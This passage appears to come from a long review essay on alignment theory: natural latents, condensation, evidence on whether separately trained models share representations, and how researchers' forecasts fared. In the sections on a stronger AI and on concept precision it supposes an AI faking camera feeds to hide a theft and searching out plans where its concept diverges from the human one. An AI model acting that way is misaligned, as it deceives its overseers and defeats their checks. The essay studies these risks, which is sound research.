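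No weaker condition is enough. Suppose Bob uses *X*₁ itself as his latent, which is allowed because someone who already knows *X*₁ learns nothing more about it from *X*₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of *X*₁ alone. Bob could also use *X*₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

If the mediation error is at most ε_med and each redundancy error is at most ε_red, someone who knows Λ^B has at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Λ^A. In the coin example, Bob's latent could be the bias and Alice's could be whether the first batch was mostly heads. The bound is then 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, so Bob can nearly always work out Alice's latent. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for instance by treating 1,000 rolls of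 a die as two batches of 500.

If two agents use natural latents over the same observables, each agent's latent determines the other's. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains that this makes the natural latent approximately unique, apart from how its values are labelled.

This is progress on ontology identification because Christiano and colleagues had no precise reason to expect that a direct translator exists, and the theorem gives such a reason for a certain class of concepts. However, it doesn't show how to find the translator. The function from Bob's concepts to Alice's might be impractical to compute, and the theorem doesn't specify which part of a neural network to read. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

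### A failed proof and its replacement

The program has used two definitions of a natural latent. The one above is deterministic, because each part of the world determines Λ. The stochastic definition requires only that someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about Λ from the other. The coin's exact bias comes much closer to meeting this definition. The first batch provides about 4.4 bits of information about the bias, and the second adds about half a bit.

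Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner theorems. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. They offered a bounty for a proof in April 2025, and in August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They expected the result to underlie nearly all their later work on the subject.

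The proof relied on an earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling replaces Λ with a new variable, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given only one part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had shown that resampling multiplies the redundancy error by at most nine.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake. The proof shrank all the errors towards zero and then used an approximation that works when two probability distributions are nearly identical. But this also shrank some of the probabilities as fast as the differences between the two distributions, so the distributions never became close in relative terms. Gillen and Harwood first found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and then one in which it could grow without limit. After checking the counterexample, Wentworth and Lorell were more than 80% sure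 that this was a fatal flaw for "a pretty big chunk of our theory".

The translation theorem still holds because its proof uses only deterministic latents, but its scope is now less certain. Wentworth and Lorell wrote *Natural Latents* in deterministic terms because they believed this sacrificed no generality, and an update to the forum version withdrew that claim.

In October 2025 Lorell proved a version of the resampling result with a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically. Under this measure, resampling increases each error to at most five times the original total. That repaired the step but not the main proof. In August 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic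 latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Other contributors, also using AI, reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to more than two observables. They also showed that the factor can't be lower than about 1.95.

A factor of 96 is too large to be useful in the coin example. The coin's bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits. A constant latent already has an error of only 3.9 bits, because that is all the information the batches share. A factor of 2 would give a useful guarantee. Lorell did not write out the argument in prose and hopes that a tighter proof will be easier to understand. One researcher who helped extend the result doubted that it was especially important for the wider program.

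### The critiques of 2023

In their March 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques*, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out several of Wentworth's proofs in detail and argued that the theorems fell well short of supporting the natural abstraction hypothesis.

They argued in part that the theorems concerned infinite limits. The Telephone Theorem, for example, describes an infinitely long chain, while people form concepts about things a few metres away. Wentworth and Lorell's later work largely resolves this objection. *Natural Latents: The Math* added error terms, so its results apply to finite systems such as two batches of coin flips.

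Chan and colleagues also pointed out that no theorem showed that different minds would learn these abstractions. The 2025 paper gives an argument that they would. Every latent that satisfies mediation determines the natural latent, so the natural latent is the smallest one that satisfies mediation. A system with limited capacity that predicts one part of the world from another would therefore benefit from storing it. A system that must work with some inputs missing would also benefit, because the natural latent is the largest quantity it could recover from any single input. Wentworth and Lorell call these intuitive expectations, and they have not proved that gradient descent produces networks that store natural latents.

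The objection about **the choice of variables** is harder to answer. Whether information is redundant depends on how one divides the world into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Suppose two pixels are always the same colour, either black or white. The colour is a natural latent, because either pixel reveals it. The same image can also be described by the colour of the left pixel and whether the right one differs from it. This description contains the same information, but the second variable is always "no", so the two variables share no information and the colour is no longer a natural latent. The theory is circular if choosing the right variables already requires the right concepts.

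Wentworth and Lorell deal with this by explicitly assuming that the two agents can agree on some way to divide up what they observe. They typically picture *X*₁ and *X*₂ as separated in space or time. This is a reasonable starting point, since a person and an AI may both keep track of where and when things happen, even if they share few other concepts. It reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it, because locations don't determine how large the parts should be. Size matters in the coin example, where the bias is a fairly good latent over batches of 1,000 flips but a useless one over single flips.

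Chan and colleagues also criticised the program's methods, including its informal mathematics and small number of experiments. The resampling error supports the criticism of informality, because an important proof relied on a faulty step until outsiders tested it numerically. The replacement proof has been checked by computer, which is a far higher standard of rigour.

Nate Soares published a shorter and harsher review later that month. He liked Wentworth's intuitions and the ambition to solve the whole alignment problem, but found the technical ideas oversold and underwhelming on close inspection. The translation theorem is a stronger result than anything the program had in 2023, because it gives a necessary and sufficient condition. But it follows quickly from strong assumptions, so a critic who thought the hard part was connecting the mathematics to real minds could still hold that view.

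### When the AI knows more

In ELK, the AI predicts better than the human, so the two don't agree on all probabilities. The theorem requires agreement only about the chosen observables, and its proof requires even less. Steps 1 to 4 still hold in Bob's model if Alice's two ways of working out her latent always give the same answer there. For example, Bob may think a theft is much more likely than Alice does, but her concept is still a function of his latents as long as both of her signs of a theft appear together in his model.

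Tampering can make the signs disagree. Suppose *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two camera feeds, and Alice believes that both show the diamond if it is in the vault and neither does if it is gone. Bob is an AI that knows one feed will be fake in 1% of cases. In those cases *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) differ, so Alice's latent has no definite value in Bob's model. The resulting redundancy error is at most 0.08 bits. The error terms are averages, so a latent can be almost perfectly natural overall and still fail in every case of tampering. ARC's worst-case standard was meant to exclude methods that fail this way.

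If the AI fakes both feeds, the signs agree again, but both are wrong. The redundancy condition means that anyone can compute a natural latent from either observable. A natural latent over what people see therefore can't contain anything hidden from them, so a reporter that gave its value would be a human simulator.

The theorem can cover hidden facts only if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are parts of the world that people don't directly observe, such as the two halves of the diamond. If one half is in the vault, so is the other, and an AI with a far better model of burglary would probably make the same prediction. The theorem then implies that the AI's latents determine where the diamond is, provided that they account for all the dependence between the halves. But people can't check the answer against what they see, and researchers would first have to find the two halves in the AI's model, which is itself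 an ontology identification problem.

### Which concepts are natural latents?

In the 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell calculate errors only for the coin. They argue informally that a gas's temperature is a natural latent, because any sizeable region of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of it, and the details of distant regions are almost independent given the temperature. They make similar arguments for the bias of a die and for whatever changes slowly in a system where everything else changes fast. None of these examples is close to concepts like "alive", "harm" or "honest".

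The redness of a marker may be a natural latent over parts of the marker, and the redness of a car may be one over parts of the car, but this doesn't explain why both are the same property. That question led to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, which proves that a sufficiently robust natural latent over a mixture of situations is also natural in each of them.

A reader of Wentworth's 2025 plan thought the theory groups together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree", a distinction linguists treat as elementary. The reader compared the program to philosophers who leap from a few examples to a general law, and recommended studying many individual words first. Another reader doubted that there could be a single formula for good concepts, any more than there is one for a strong economy. Both objections are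 about how much the theory covers, so they would still apply even if all its theorems were correct.

The plan left the connection to neural networks open. It described singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible weights, as probably a necessary tool, but one that doesn't directly answer the central question of how a network represents the structure of its environment. A commenter objected that the basic version of this theory describes an ideal learner that compares every possible setting of the weights. Gradient descent explores only a small neighbourhood at a time, so it may never reach some solutions that the ideal learner would find.

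The plan also covered how concepts fit together. Circuit diagrams, flow charts and many other technical drawings consist of boxes joined by wires, and Wentworth wanted to know whether all high-level descriptions must take this form. A reader suggested that people may draw only systems that are simple enough to draw. For example, methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C because of a vast number of small interactions between molecules, and no textbook has a diagram of these interactions because nobody could follow one. If the reader is right, the common format is evidence about the limits of human thought, and an AI without those limits might organise its knowledge differently.

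### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, is a rival account of shared concepts that deals with whole systems of concepts. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the answers are in notebooks tagged with the questions they help to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to minimize the total text fetched. Two subjects that both use differential equations should share a notebook on differential equations, so that the clerk never fetches the same material twice.

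*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) works through a small example. A fair coin flip decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently at random, each either "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. One can store each word separately, or store the topic once and then record which of its two words appears in each position. The table shows how many bits must be read.

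| Words asked about | Information they contain | Words stored separately | Topic tagged for all three words | Topic tagged only for words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the arrangement with the topic tagged for all three words never requires reading more than necessary. Eisenstat calls such an arrangement a perfect condensation. He proved that in any two perfect condensations of the same variables, a concept taken together with all the broader ones that apply to its variables contains the same information. An approximate version of the result covers nearly perfect arrangements.

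In Kirchner's example the topic is also a natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent given the topic. More generally, any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error, and the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's result. Condensation adds a way to handle many concepts at different levels, each of which may concern only some of the variables.

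Condensation also shares some of the older theory's weaknesses. Demski notes in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that both theories start from a few variables the agents already share, such as the readings of scientific instruments. Kirchner points out that choosing different variables would change what the concepts are about. Demski adds that condensation does not account for how much computation is needed, and that fetching notebooks by tag is an artificial model of thought.

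Perfect condensations don't always exist, even approximately. One counterexample is two fair coin flips and a third variable that records whether they match. Any two of the three determine the remaining one, yet no two share information. Storing the three separately means reading 3 bits to answer a question about all of them, although together they contain only 2. Every other arrangement requires reading too much for some other question.

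A perfect condensation also requires that any single variable be enough to recover every concept that contributes to it. A coin's bias fails this test if each variable is a single flip. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) therefore proposes a weaker standard, in which any sufficiently large group of the relevant variables must be enough to recover the concept. This standard would cover 2,000 separate flips without first sorting them into batches, so it removes one of the arbitrary choices that natural latents require.

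Under the weaker standard, Eisenstat expects two good systems of concepts to match one to one if each system's concepts apply to clearly different sets of variables. Otherwise, each concept in one system should be determined by a small group of concepts in the other. For example, two people might divide a random walk (a path that moves up or down by chance at each step) into stretches with different end points. Their stretches wouldn't match exactly, but each stretch could be worked out from a few of the other person's. Translation between a person and an AI might have to work the same way, with no single part of the AI's model corresponding to "diamond".

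Eisenstat presented a proof of approximate uniqueness in *Concepts, information, and objectivity* (September 2026). The theory lacks realistic examples. Eisenstat's main example is a collection of biased dice whose rolls people observe in combination, which Eisenstat admits is rather artificial. Kirchner tried the scoring rule on small language models but did not test whether two good representations agree. Visual scenes are difficult because their features overlap at many scales. For example, to work out the rough shape of a tree, one may need to see a branch, which has its own shape. Eisenstat sees reasons to doubt that the colours at different points of a scene would meet even the weaker standard.

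## Do real models learn the shared abstractions that the theory expects?

The theorems about natural latents don't show that trained networks contain any. Wentworth and Lorell's experiments confirmed one prediction in a simple simulation but produced little clear evidence about trained networks. Other researchers have found that separately trained models represent the world in broadly similar ways. But the similarity between image and text models is coarse, and much of it could come from the human data the models learn from.

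### Wentworth's simulations

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims, each with its own kind of experiment:

- **Abstractability.** The information about a system that matters far away fits into a short summary. To test this, simulate something realistic in detail and measure how long the summary has to be.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use. To test this, check whether people recognise them.
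- **Convergence.** Many kinds of mind learn the same summaries. To test this, train a network in a simulated world whose abstractions are already known, then look for them inside the network.

Wentworth tested the first claim in April 2021, in *Computing Natural Abstractions*. He simulated 50,000 variables spread over a plane, each a weighted sum of a few nearby variables plus random noise. He picked two distant groups, of 109 and 129 variables, and calculated how many numbers it would take to summarise everything the first group revealed about the second.

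The calculation uses a table of covariances, which measure how strongly each variable in one group varies with each variable in the other. Suppose one hidden quantity with a variance of 1 affects two variables in the first group with weights 1 and 2, and two in the second group with weights 3 and 1. The table's rows are then (3, 1) and (6, 2). The second row is double the first, so a single pattern links the groups and one number is enough.

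In the simulation, the summary needed at most seven numbers, and probably about three. Wentworth then compared the first group with a third one and again needed about three. The two most important numbers were almost the same as before, with correlations of about 0.996. Enlarging a group added variables to its edge but did not lengthen the summary, so the summary was not just a list of the edge variables.

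This prediction was derived from the theory and it held, but the simulated world made that more likely because its variables interacted only with their neighbours. When Wentworth linked them at random instead, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers and matched less reliably. Passing information through many random linear steps also tends to leave a few combinations dominant, so the result may reflect a general property of linear systems. The simulation contained no learning network and nothing that people have a name for.

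Wentworth hoped to move on to more realistic systems by treating them as approximately linear within small regions. This failed because many realistic systems are chaotic. Their paths leave any small region and later return close to where they started, so nobody can tell from one region which information the system will lose.

Exact calculation was impractical too. If each of 100 patches of wood in a chair can be in ten states, a full table of their joint probabilities has 10^100 entries. Wentworth soon dropped the linear approach and went back to theory. When he reviewed the project in September 2021, he had not yet started the experiments on human compatibility or convergence.

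### From handwritten digits to an image editor

A year later, Wentworth still had no efficient algorithm for finding abstractions in simulated worlds. *The Plan 2022 Update* reports two smaller experiments, which he had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried and failed to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life. He had also looked for "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, and this had "worked quite well".

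In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor by finding natural latents inside a standard image generator and letting users change them. If the latents matched human concepts, each change would alter something recognisable in the picture. To save time, they tried the easiest method at every step. The editor did not work very well. They learned little from the failure, and *The Plan − 2024 Update* calls the project "a pretty major mistake".

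A reader asked how this fit with the success reported in 2022. Wentworth replied that the earlier network was small and trained on handwritten digits, and that the two experiments had worked about equally well, but he had raised the standard. In 2022 he wanted to move anything in the picture in any natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

These experiments are therefore only weak evidence for or against the hypothesis. Wentworth reported no score for either experiment, and a similar result counted as a success one year and a failure the next. The shortcuts in the second project could also explain why it failed. Wentworth and Lorell then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped to automatically find the summary quantities that people now choose by hand when simulating a fluid at several scales, but the work yielded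 nothing notable.

Wentworth prefers image networks to language models because text is a human description of the world. A language model might reveal how the words "human" and "dog" are related, but he wants to know about physical humans and dogs. Readers objected that images are messy grids of pixels, whereas text corresponds much more directly to concepts people understand. That may make language models easier to interpret, but they are a poor test of convergence because their training data already contain names for human concepts.

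### Do image and language models agree?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as networks grow and learn from more data, they converge on the same representation of reality, whether they learn from images, text or something else. An online directory of research agendas, *Natural abstractions*, lists their paper among the outputs of work on natural abstractions, but doesn't list any of the four as working on that agenda. The paper's conclusion resembles Wentworth's convergence claim. But the theory of natural latents doesn't specify how similar two networks should be by the measure Huh and colleagues used, so the result was not a prediction derived from the theory.

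They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to image models and the captions to language models, and recorded the models' internal values. These values place each item at a point in a space, where a model puts items close together if it represents them as similar. For each item *i*, let *N*_A(*i*) be its *k* nearest neighbours according to the image model and *N*_B(*i*) its *k* nearest according to the language model. The item's score is the share of neighbours that the models have in common:

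|*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all items. It is 1 if every item has the same neighbours in both models and 0 if none of the neighbours match.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with three families of language models (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) and five families of image models, 204 pairs in total. Like Huh and colleagues, they found that more capable language models agreed better with image models. However, the better scores are still low in absolute terms, and they depend on the number of candidate items.

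Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Back into Plato's Cave* with the image model DINOv2 and a version of OpenLLaMA. They kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched larger collections for their neighbours in each model.

| Items to choose from | Neighbours per item | Score | Average number shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 1.35 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
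| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With 1,024 items, the models share 1.35 of their ten neighbours on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Koepke and colleagues explain that in a small collection, two models may match an item with the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. For example, both may match a car with the only other car. In a larger collection, the image model can match it with a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car.

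The score on the large collection is still far above chance, because a random choice would almost never match. The score also stays about the same as the collection grows if the number of neighbours is always 1% of the collection. But 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, so this is agreement about broad categories. Pairs of models trained on the same type of data keep agreeing on close neighbours even in large collections.

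### How much of the trend is real?

Gröger and colleagues found a different problem with measures that compare the overall arrangement of items in two models. Networks with more internal values per item score higher on these measures, even when the networks are unrelated. If two unrelated networks have *d*₁ and *d*₂ independent values per item, each with variance 1, the true covariances between them are all zero, but the squared sample covariances over *n* items add up to *d*₁*d*₂/(*n* − 1) on average, which grows with the size of the networks. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is *k*/(*n* − 1) for networks of any size.

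Deeper networks also have an advantage because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 32-layer models give 1,024.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, then repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. Let τ be the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. For a measure with a maximum of 1, an original score *s* becomes

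max((*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), 0).

For example, if *s* is 0.40 and τ is 0.25, the corrected score is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

After this correction, most of the trend disappeared for measures of overall arrangement. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure and from 0.89 to 0.39 on another. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. More able language models matched image models better on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart items are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

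Koepke and colleagues doubt that these neighbourhoods are local, because with about 1,000 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours can be quite unlike it. The measure may therefore detect only shared categories, and the part of the trend that survived the correction would then be another sign of the same coarse agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) answers that the drop in large collections is at least partly an effect of scale, because keeping *k* fixed while adding items makes the test stricter. Koepke and colleagues largely accept this, but they think a shared representation should pass the stricter test too.

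They also found that the trend levels off for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, but they agree that an image model and a language model remain much less alike than two models of the same kind. In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement. The evidence so far supports shared broad categories, and the disagreement is mainly about how to measure anything finer.

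### Similar neighbours and shared concepts

Natural latents could explain the coarse agreement. A natural latent has to be recoverable from either of two sources, here a picture or its caption. The picture and caption may both show that the subject is a car, but only the picture shows the angle, and perhaps only the caption gives the make. "Car" could therefore be a natural latent over the pair, but the finer details could not. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tjandrasuwita and others that fits this account. It found that alignment depends on how much information two types of data share and how much is unique to each.

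But the explanation came after the results, and it would be hard to refute with these scores. Under this explanation, the angle should become a shared concept if richer captions mention it. The lack of fine-grained agreement with richer captions looks like evidence against the explanation, but a nearest-neighbour score also depends on how much weight each model gives to a concept.

Two models can both represent colour and size perfectly and still score 0 on nearest-neighbour overlap. For example, both might represent a small red object, a large red one, a small blue one and a large blue one. If the first model gives colour ten times as much weight as size, the small red object's nearest neighbour is the large red one. If the second gives size ten times as much weight as colour, the nearest neighbour is the small blue one. The models disagree in the same way about the other three objects.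 Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees only that one agent's concept is a function of the other's, and these models satisfy that.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates which items are related from how far apart they are, a distinction that earlier comparisons had blurred. It tests each both locally and across the whole collection. This makes the measurements clearer, but testing natural latents would still require finding specific concepts in each model and checking whether one model's concept determines the other's.

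### Translating between models

Learning a map from one model's internal values to another's comes closer to such a test. Koepke and colleagues list several successful examples. In 2023, Merullo and others connected image models to language models with a linear map. In 2026, Gupta and others mapped between separately trained models of images and text using a rotation or reflection, which leaves all distances unchanged.

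These maps usually require paired examples. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and others worked without pairs to translate between text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent passages. Their method relies partly on cycle consistency. One translator converts model A's embeddings into model B's format, another converts them back, and both are trained so that the round trip returns the original. The translated embeddings must also resemble ones that model B produces, because any reversible scrambling would pass the round-trip test.

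The success of an unpaired method is stronger evidence of shared structure than a nearest-neighbour score, because the method would have little to match if two models arranged meanings in unrelated ways. But all the models learned from human text, so this success doesn't show that a mind that learned from something else would arrange its concepts the same way. Koepke and colleagues caution that the translation and matching results often cited as evidence of convergence come from restricted settings and don't scale to real-world data of several types.

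A map between two models doesn't label the concepts in either. It may help someone find "diamond" in model B, but only if they have already found it in model A. Matching a model's concepts directly to human ones would require using a person as one of the two models, and nobody can record a person's concepts as a list of numbers, as they can with a model's.

### Do individual features recur?

Dravid and others (2023) found individual units, which they called Rosetta neurons, that respond to similar visual concepts in image models with different designs, tasks and training data. This is encouraging for the convergence claim, since the units correspond to things people recognise. But Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) swapped layers between image networks and found that early layers, which usually detect simple patterns such as edges, were more interchangeable than later ones. This suggests that agreement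 may be weaker for more abstract concepts.

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to look for recurring features in language models. The autoencoders break a network's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Wentworth agrees that such features are common in the world but thinks they are "probably far from a complete catalogue" of the patterns that networks represent. Even if every sparse feature recurred in every model, that would meet only part of what his hypothesis requires.

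Networks can also do the same task with different internals. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one by Smith and others and one by Kumar and others, in which models behaved alike but their internal representations did not match. ARC saw this on a small scale in AlgZoo, where it could not match most of a trained network's units to those of a handmade network for the same task. Researchers therefore can't infer shared concepts from shared behaviour, but these results don't refute the convergence claim, because networks may store the same concept in different forms.

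### Shared world or shared data?

Two models may resemble each other because the world favours certain concepts, or because both learned from people. The models in these comparisons make it hard to separate the two explanations. OpenLLaMA is an open reproduction of LLaMA, so those two families are not independent. Two of the five image families consist of CLIP models, which learned directly from human descriptions by matching pictures with captions from the web. DINOv2 did not learn from captions, but people still chose what to photograph. Huh and colleagues named training data among the likely causes of convergence, along with model size and training tasks.

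Models with less human language in their training are a better test. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hadgi and others, which found that models trained only on three-dimensional shapes aligned less well with text unless the researchers carefully chose which part of the representation to compare. The weaker alignment fits the idea that human descriptions strengthen the usual agreement, but it may also arise because shapes share less information with text than photographs do.

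AlphaZero is still the best example of a model converging on human concepts without human data. It learned familiar chess concepts, but also useful ones that grandmasters had to learn, so human and machine concepts overlap only partly in chess. The overlap may be smaller in an open-ended world without fixed rules.

Natural abstractions and shared data can both explain why models learn human concepts. If human concepts are natural, human data will be full of them, and models will learn them from both sources. But the difference matters for an AI that eventually learns mostly from its own experience, because it might not keep concepts that it acquired only by imitating people.

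### Would similar concepts be precise enough?

Even strong agreement on ordinary cases may not be enough if an AI searches hard for plans that satisfy a concept. Suppose the AI's concept of a safe diamond agrees with the human one in 99.9% of cases. Among a million comparable plans, the two would disagree on about 1,000. If some of those rank as safest under the AI's concept, a search for the best plan will find them.

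A reader of *The Plan 2022 Update* raised this objection using the example of trees. An AI may learn roughly what trees are, but its behaviour could depend on borderline questions, such as whether a palm counts as one. Another commenter replied that natural abstractions don't have sharp boundaries, and that a concept is more like a cluster of similar things, described by its centre and spread. The reader answered that different training data would shift the centre and spread, and that even a small shift would reclassify many borderline cases, where most of the danger may lie.

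Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not settle this exchange, because its error terms are averages. The scores above do not settle it either. A real diamond and a convincing fake look alike and have similar captions, so they could be close neighbours in every model. The mutual nearest-neighbour score could then be perfect even if every model treated the two as nearly the same.

### A test that could separate the explanations

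To test natural latents, researchers need a case where the theory predicts a result that shared data alone would not explain. They could build two simulated worlds, each with two halves, where the halves share the same amount of information in both worlds but only one world has a natural latent.

In the first world, both halves contain the same yes-or-no fact, and the answer is "yes" about 12% of the time. Each half carries 0.53 bits of information about the other, and the fact is an exact natural latent. In the second world, each half has its own yes-or-no fact. Both answers are equally common, and the two facts agree 90% of the time, like the pair of sensors in the earlier example. The halves again share 0.53 bits, but they have no good natural latent. One network might store the left half's fact and another the right half's, and neither fact fully determines the other.

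Researchers would build many facts of each kind into the worlds, then train networks with different designs on the same data within each world. If concepts translated much better between networks in the first world than in the second, that would support the theory, because shared data alone would not explain the difference. If they translated equally well in both, the similarity would have some cause other than natural latents. If they translated poorly in the first world, training would not reliably produce the concepts the theory predicts.

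This would test only convergence. To test human compatibility, researchers would have to calculate the natural latents of a realistic simulation and then check whether people recognise them. That calculation requires the algorithm Wentworth was looking for in 2021.

Wentworth, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, proposes training networks with different designs on pictures or videos of the real world and looking for what they represent in common. He describes this part of the work as wide open and gives no results. This comparison would avoid the human influence in text, but people still decide what to film and how to frame it, so the networks could agree because they had learned from those choices.

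## How did the researchers' own forecasts turn out?

The researchers missed most of the deadlines they set for usable methods, although ARC published its main theorem about random networks roughly when it said it would. Some of the larger forecasts have no deadline or are still open.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | ARC | By the end of 2022, significant progress towards a solution to ELK or a clear sense of why it is hard | Partly met |
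| December 2021 | Wentworth | Algorithms that extract abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | Missed |
| December 2021 | Wentworth | A workable paradigm for alignment research in about five years | Wentworth largely gave up on this by the end of 2024 |
| 2021, published in 2022 | Wentworth | Core theory in about three years, practical use after five more | Theory unfinished, practical deadline still ahead |
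| 2022 | Xu | "Maybe 1/3rd chance" of a full worst-case solution to ELK | No solution, no deadline |
| Late 2022 | Christiano | Significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking whether they apply | Missed, judging by published work |
| Late 2022 | Wentworth | 40% chance that alignment research converges on decoding networks' internal language within one to two years | Did not happen |
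| November 2025 | Neyman | Results on random networks ready to publish in "the coming months" | Met in May 2026 |
| Summer 2026 | Christiano | About a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals | Open |

### ARC's deadlines

The ELK report's forecast was easy to meet because either a solution or a clearer sense of the difficulty would satisfy it. By the end of 2022, Christiano and colleagues had no solution, but they understood the difficulty better because the contest had shown why so many penalties fail as predictors grow. They had not found a fundamental obstacle and did not know whether one existed.

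Xu's one-in-three estimate is harder to judge. ARC's failure to find a worst-case solution in five years is only weak evidence against it, because ARC spent much of that time on other questions.

Christiano made a more specific forecast in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, which divided ARC's plan into three steps:

1. Define "explanation" formally.
2. Find explanations for a model's important behaviours.
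3. Check whether a particular case of a behaviour has a given explanation.

He had some intuition for why steps 1 and 3 should be possible and expected significant progress within six months. He had no simple argument that step 2 was feasible, so he called it the main technical risk.

Christiano was right to worry about step 2, but steps 1 and 3, which he felt better about, are also unfinished and have gone much more slowly than he expected. For step 1, ARC had largely set aside its search for a general formal language for explanations by early 2025. Step 3, mechanistic anomaly detection, still lacked even a precise conjecture in 2026.

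Eric Neyman, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote in 2025 that ARC's theoretical progress was the fastest Neyman had seen since first interning there in 2022. Neyman credited ARC's new, narrower goal of outperforming random sampling, describing it as "more concrete and more directly tied to useful applications" than its earlier goals.

Neyman's publication forecast was a fairly safe one, because ARC already had a working algorithm for random networks and a sketch of the proof.

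### Wentworth's plan, year by year

In *The Plan*, from December 2021, Wentworth gave himself a better than even chance of solving alignment in time, with a median estimate of 10 to 15 years until human-level AI. He expected alignment researchers to go from not knowing which questions to ask to having a general roadmap and set of tools within about five years. He expected his own algorithms for finding abstractions much sooner, and hoped engineers would start applying them to neural networks in 2022 while he moved on to other problems.

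A year later, in the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he wrote that the algorithms "basically didn't happen". He still thought he was on schedule. He had privately estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, and his theory was advancing faster than expected while its practical use was only slightly behind. He acknowledged that this can be a sign that a theory is losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about.

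Another reader repeated the warning after the image editor failed. Wentworth replied that putting the theory into practice had been about as difficult as he expected. That may be true of his expectations in 2022, but a year earlier he had hoped to demonstrate algorithms within six months.

The three years Wentworth had allowed for the core theory ran out at the end of 2024. In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, he called natural latents "a major foothold" but said the search for the next one was wide open. He and Lorell still lacked a theory of how to represent the information that natural latents pick out. They also had no general account of high-level laws, such as the gas laws, or of how to generate a realistic small piece of a system from its high-level description.

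Wentworth's 40% forecast about the field also failed. In 2026 Christiano sorted most alignment research into work on how models generalise, on preventing malicious behaviour and on detecting misalignment. Decoding networks' internal language is at most part of that work. But a 40% forecast should fail more often than it succeeds, so this failure is little evidence about his judgement.

His five-year forecast mattered more, because much of his optimism depended on it. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm, and he put the chance of a good outcome "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He thought this was possible because working with Lorell had already roughly tripled his productivity.

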